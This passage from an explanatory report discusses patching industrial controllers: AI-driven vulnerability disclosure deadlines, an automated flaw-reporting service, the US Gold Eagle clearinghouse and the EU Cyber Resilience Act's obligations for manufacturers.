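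A short lead could even make the controller less secure, because attackers can study the patches to find the flaws, and in this example more than four-fifths of plants would not have installed the patches when the lead ended. Whether those plants are worse off depends on how soon attackers would have found the same flaws without the patches. A utility would probably benefit from the lead overall if it patched the gateway promptly and let few machines communicate with the controller.

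### Deadlines for disclosure

Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic will shorten the usual 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. It aims to publish details of critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and of others after 45, or as soon as a patch is out. A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are already using a flaw, the target is seven days. Full technical details normally follow 30 days after the patch.

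The policy applies to open-source software and to closed software that Anthropic has permission to search. It will therefore affect most PLCs mainly through the open-source components inside them.

Industrial firmware cannot be patched within these deadlines. If Anthropic, with permission, found a high-severity flaw in the PLC maker's own code, the new firmware would come out 105 days after the report, and the average plant would install it after 317 days.

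| Deadline after the report | Details public before the firmware is out | Details public before the average plant installs it |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 15 days | 227 days |
| 30 days | 75 days | 287 days |
| 30 days plus a 14-day extension | 61 days | 273 days |

The 30-day deadline lengthens the average plant's exposure by about a quarter. To avoid this entirely, Anthropic would have to withhold details of the flaw for more than ten months, and an attacker might well find it in that time.

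If the utility can block the dangerous messages within a week of publication, however, it would be protected by day 37 under the shorter deadline and by day 97 under the longer one. Before publication, the utility does not know about the flaw and cannot defend against it, but an attacker may already know. Early disclosure therefore helps a utility with a suitable firewall and someone to adjust it, but hurts one that can only wait for new firmware.

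Anthropic reserves the right to move a deadline when a repair is exceptionally complex, and to withhold technical details for longer when installation is difficult or very many systems are affected. Industrial controllers seem to qualify on both grounds. But when a component is also used in phones and web servers, no single date suits everyone, because a delay for the sake of the controllers would also keep phone owners uninformed.

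### Reports that go out unchecked

Anthropic's OSS Scanner service sends findings to software projects without human review. According to Johnson, the idea came partly from maintainers who had asked for everything the models had found in their software. Projects that join receive a demonstration, an explanation and a suggested fix with each finding. Constantin adds that Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000, which would pay for little engineering time if a bad patch had to be undone.

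The service accepts established projects that have many users or a key role in security. Anthropic typically does not scan forks, which are copies developed separately from the original project. This matters for industrial products because device makers often ship altered copies of open-source components. A scan of the original's current version may find a flaw that a PLC maker's copy shares, but it cannot find one that exists only in the copy.

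Anthropic says AI models found fewer than 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the beginning of 2025 and more than 85% in 2026. If false alarms become as rare as missed flaws, reporting flaws without checking them first may soon be the sensible default. The curl project has rejected many reports, which suggests that some projects have not reached that point.

### Gold Eagle

Many organisations now search the same software and send overlapping reports about it. The US government responded with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse established by an executive order of 2 June 2026 to collect reports of flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs. White House officials said in July that it had already begun to take in and rank flaws (*White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, 2026). The Treasury, CISA and the Department of War, formerly the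 Department of Defense, run it with industry. According to The Record, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which includes CERT/CC, helped to build the platform that receives the reports. In August CISA and the Treasury released software to screen and organise the reports (Jamison, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, 2026).

Participation in the Gold Eagle clearinghouse is voluntary. In *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), the law firm K&L Gates explains that companies have no duty to report anything, and it interprets the Treasury's statements as a sign that banks will come first. WaterISAC, through which US water utilities share warnings, says in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it takes part.

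Experts say in GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that the clearinghouse also needs companies to trust it. A collection of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to a thief, and a company may hesitate to report a flaw to a government whose armed forces also break into foreign networks. A 2015 law gives legal protection to companies that share such information. When Gold Eagle started, that law was due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a senior official told reporters that without a renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged".

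The July announcement promised repairs at a speed and scale never seen before, but gave no number of flaws received or fixed. According to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, experts thought such promises overblown but expected Gold Eagle to help organisations decide what to patch first. Better priorities would be useful, since Dragos found many official severity scores to be wrong. But a national ranking cannot reflect what a particular controller does, and a flaw that ranks low for the country may be in a pumping station's only controller. Claroty, which sells security for industrial and medical equipment, advises owners to weigh each fix against their own operations.

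### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024. Unlike the American measures, it is binding. It applies to manufacturers of almost any product sold in the EU that has software and can connect to another device or a network. The Act would cover the station's PLC, gateway and vibration sensors. It exempts products that have their own EU rules, such as medical devices, cars and aircraft, as well as equipment made only for defence or national security. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

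The first major duty for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. Under Article 14, a manufacturer that learns attackers are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. The reports go to a national computer emergency team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and what they can do about it.

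Plants may benefit most from the warning to users. A utility should hear of an attack much sooner than in the cases where Dragos waited months for a vendor's advisory, and could then restrict access to the controller until new firmware is available.

The duty begins only when the manufacturer has reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw, so it does not cover the thousands of flaws that AI models have found but nobody is known to have used. Manufacturers will often lack this evidence because many plants do not monitor their control networks. An attack like the one in Minnesota might not lead to a report either, since investigators have not reported any flaw in the product.

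From 11 December 2027, when most of the other duties start to apply, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable flaws. They must ship products with secure default settings and protect them against unauthorised access, to a degree that depends on a risk assessment. This could gradually eliminate controllers that accept commands from anyone. Manufacturers must also provide free security updates, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a made-to-order product. They must publish information about the flaws they have fixed. This should help with a problem that Forescout found, where device makers kept quiet about flaws in components they had bought. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

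Under the Act, updates should install automatically by default where appropriate, but the preamble excludes industrial settings where an automatic update could interfere with operations. Manufacturers must separate security updates from new functions where technically possible, which would give the utility less changed code to test. Each update must stay available for at least ten years, so a plant that misses one outage can still install it at the next.

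Manufacturers must handle flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if people will use the product for a shorter time. The period must be longer if owners can expect to use the product for longer, and the preamble gives industrial control systems as an example. But the manufacturer sets the period and will have a financial reason to keep it short. A PLC sold in January 2028 with five years of support would lose it in January 2033, although by NIST's estimate it could still be running in 2043. Authorities can challenge a period that is too short, and how strictly they do so will matter a great deal to plants.

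### Controllers that are already installed

The main duties do not apply to equipment that was on the EU market before 11 December 2027, unless somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. The cutoff applies to the date each unit was first supplied, so a manufacturer cannot keep selling an old model indefinitely under the old rules.

| Manufacturer's duty | Unit supplied before 11 December 2027 | Unit supplied from that date |
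|---|---|---|
| Report exploited flaws and warn users | Yes, since 11 September 2026 | Yes |
| Secure default settings and access control | No | Yes |
| Security updates | No | Yes, during the support period |

A security patch that leaves the product's purpose unchanged does not normally count as a substantial modification, so manufacturers can patch old controllers without taking on the Act's other duties. The Act also exempts spare parts that replace identical components and follow the same specifications. This lets plants keep old machines running, but it also keeps the old design in use.

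The Act places duties on manufacturers, importers and distributors, but does not oblige utilities to install the updates they receive. A separate EU directive, NIS2, covers the security practices of many larger operators. Utilities outside the EU may benefit indirectly, because a manufacturer that sells one model worldwide has little reason to maintain a less secure version of its firmware for other markets.

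If the town bought its PLC in 2026 and keeps it for 20 years, the utility will run it until 2046 with no right to a patch under the Act. If the manufacturer learned that attackers were using a flaw in that model, it would have to warn the utility, which would then have to block the attack at the firewall or pay for a new controller.
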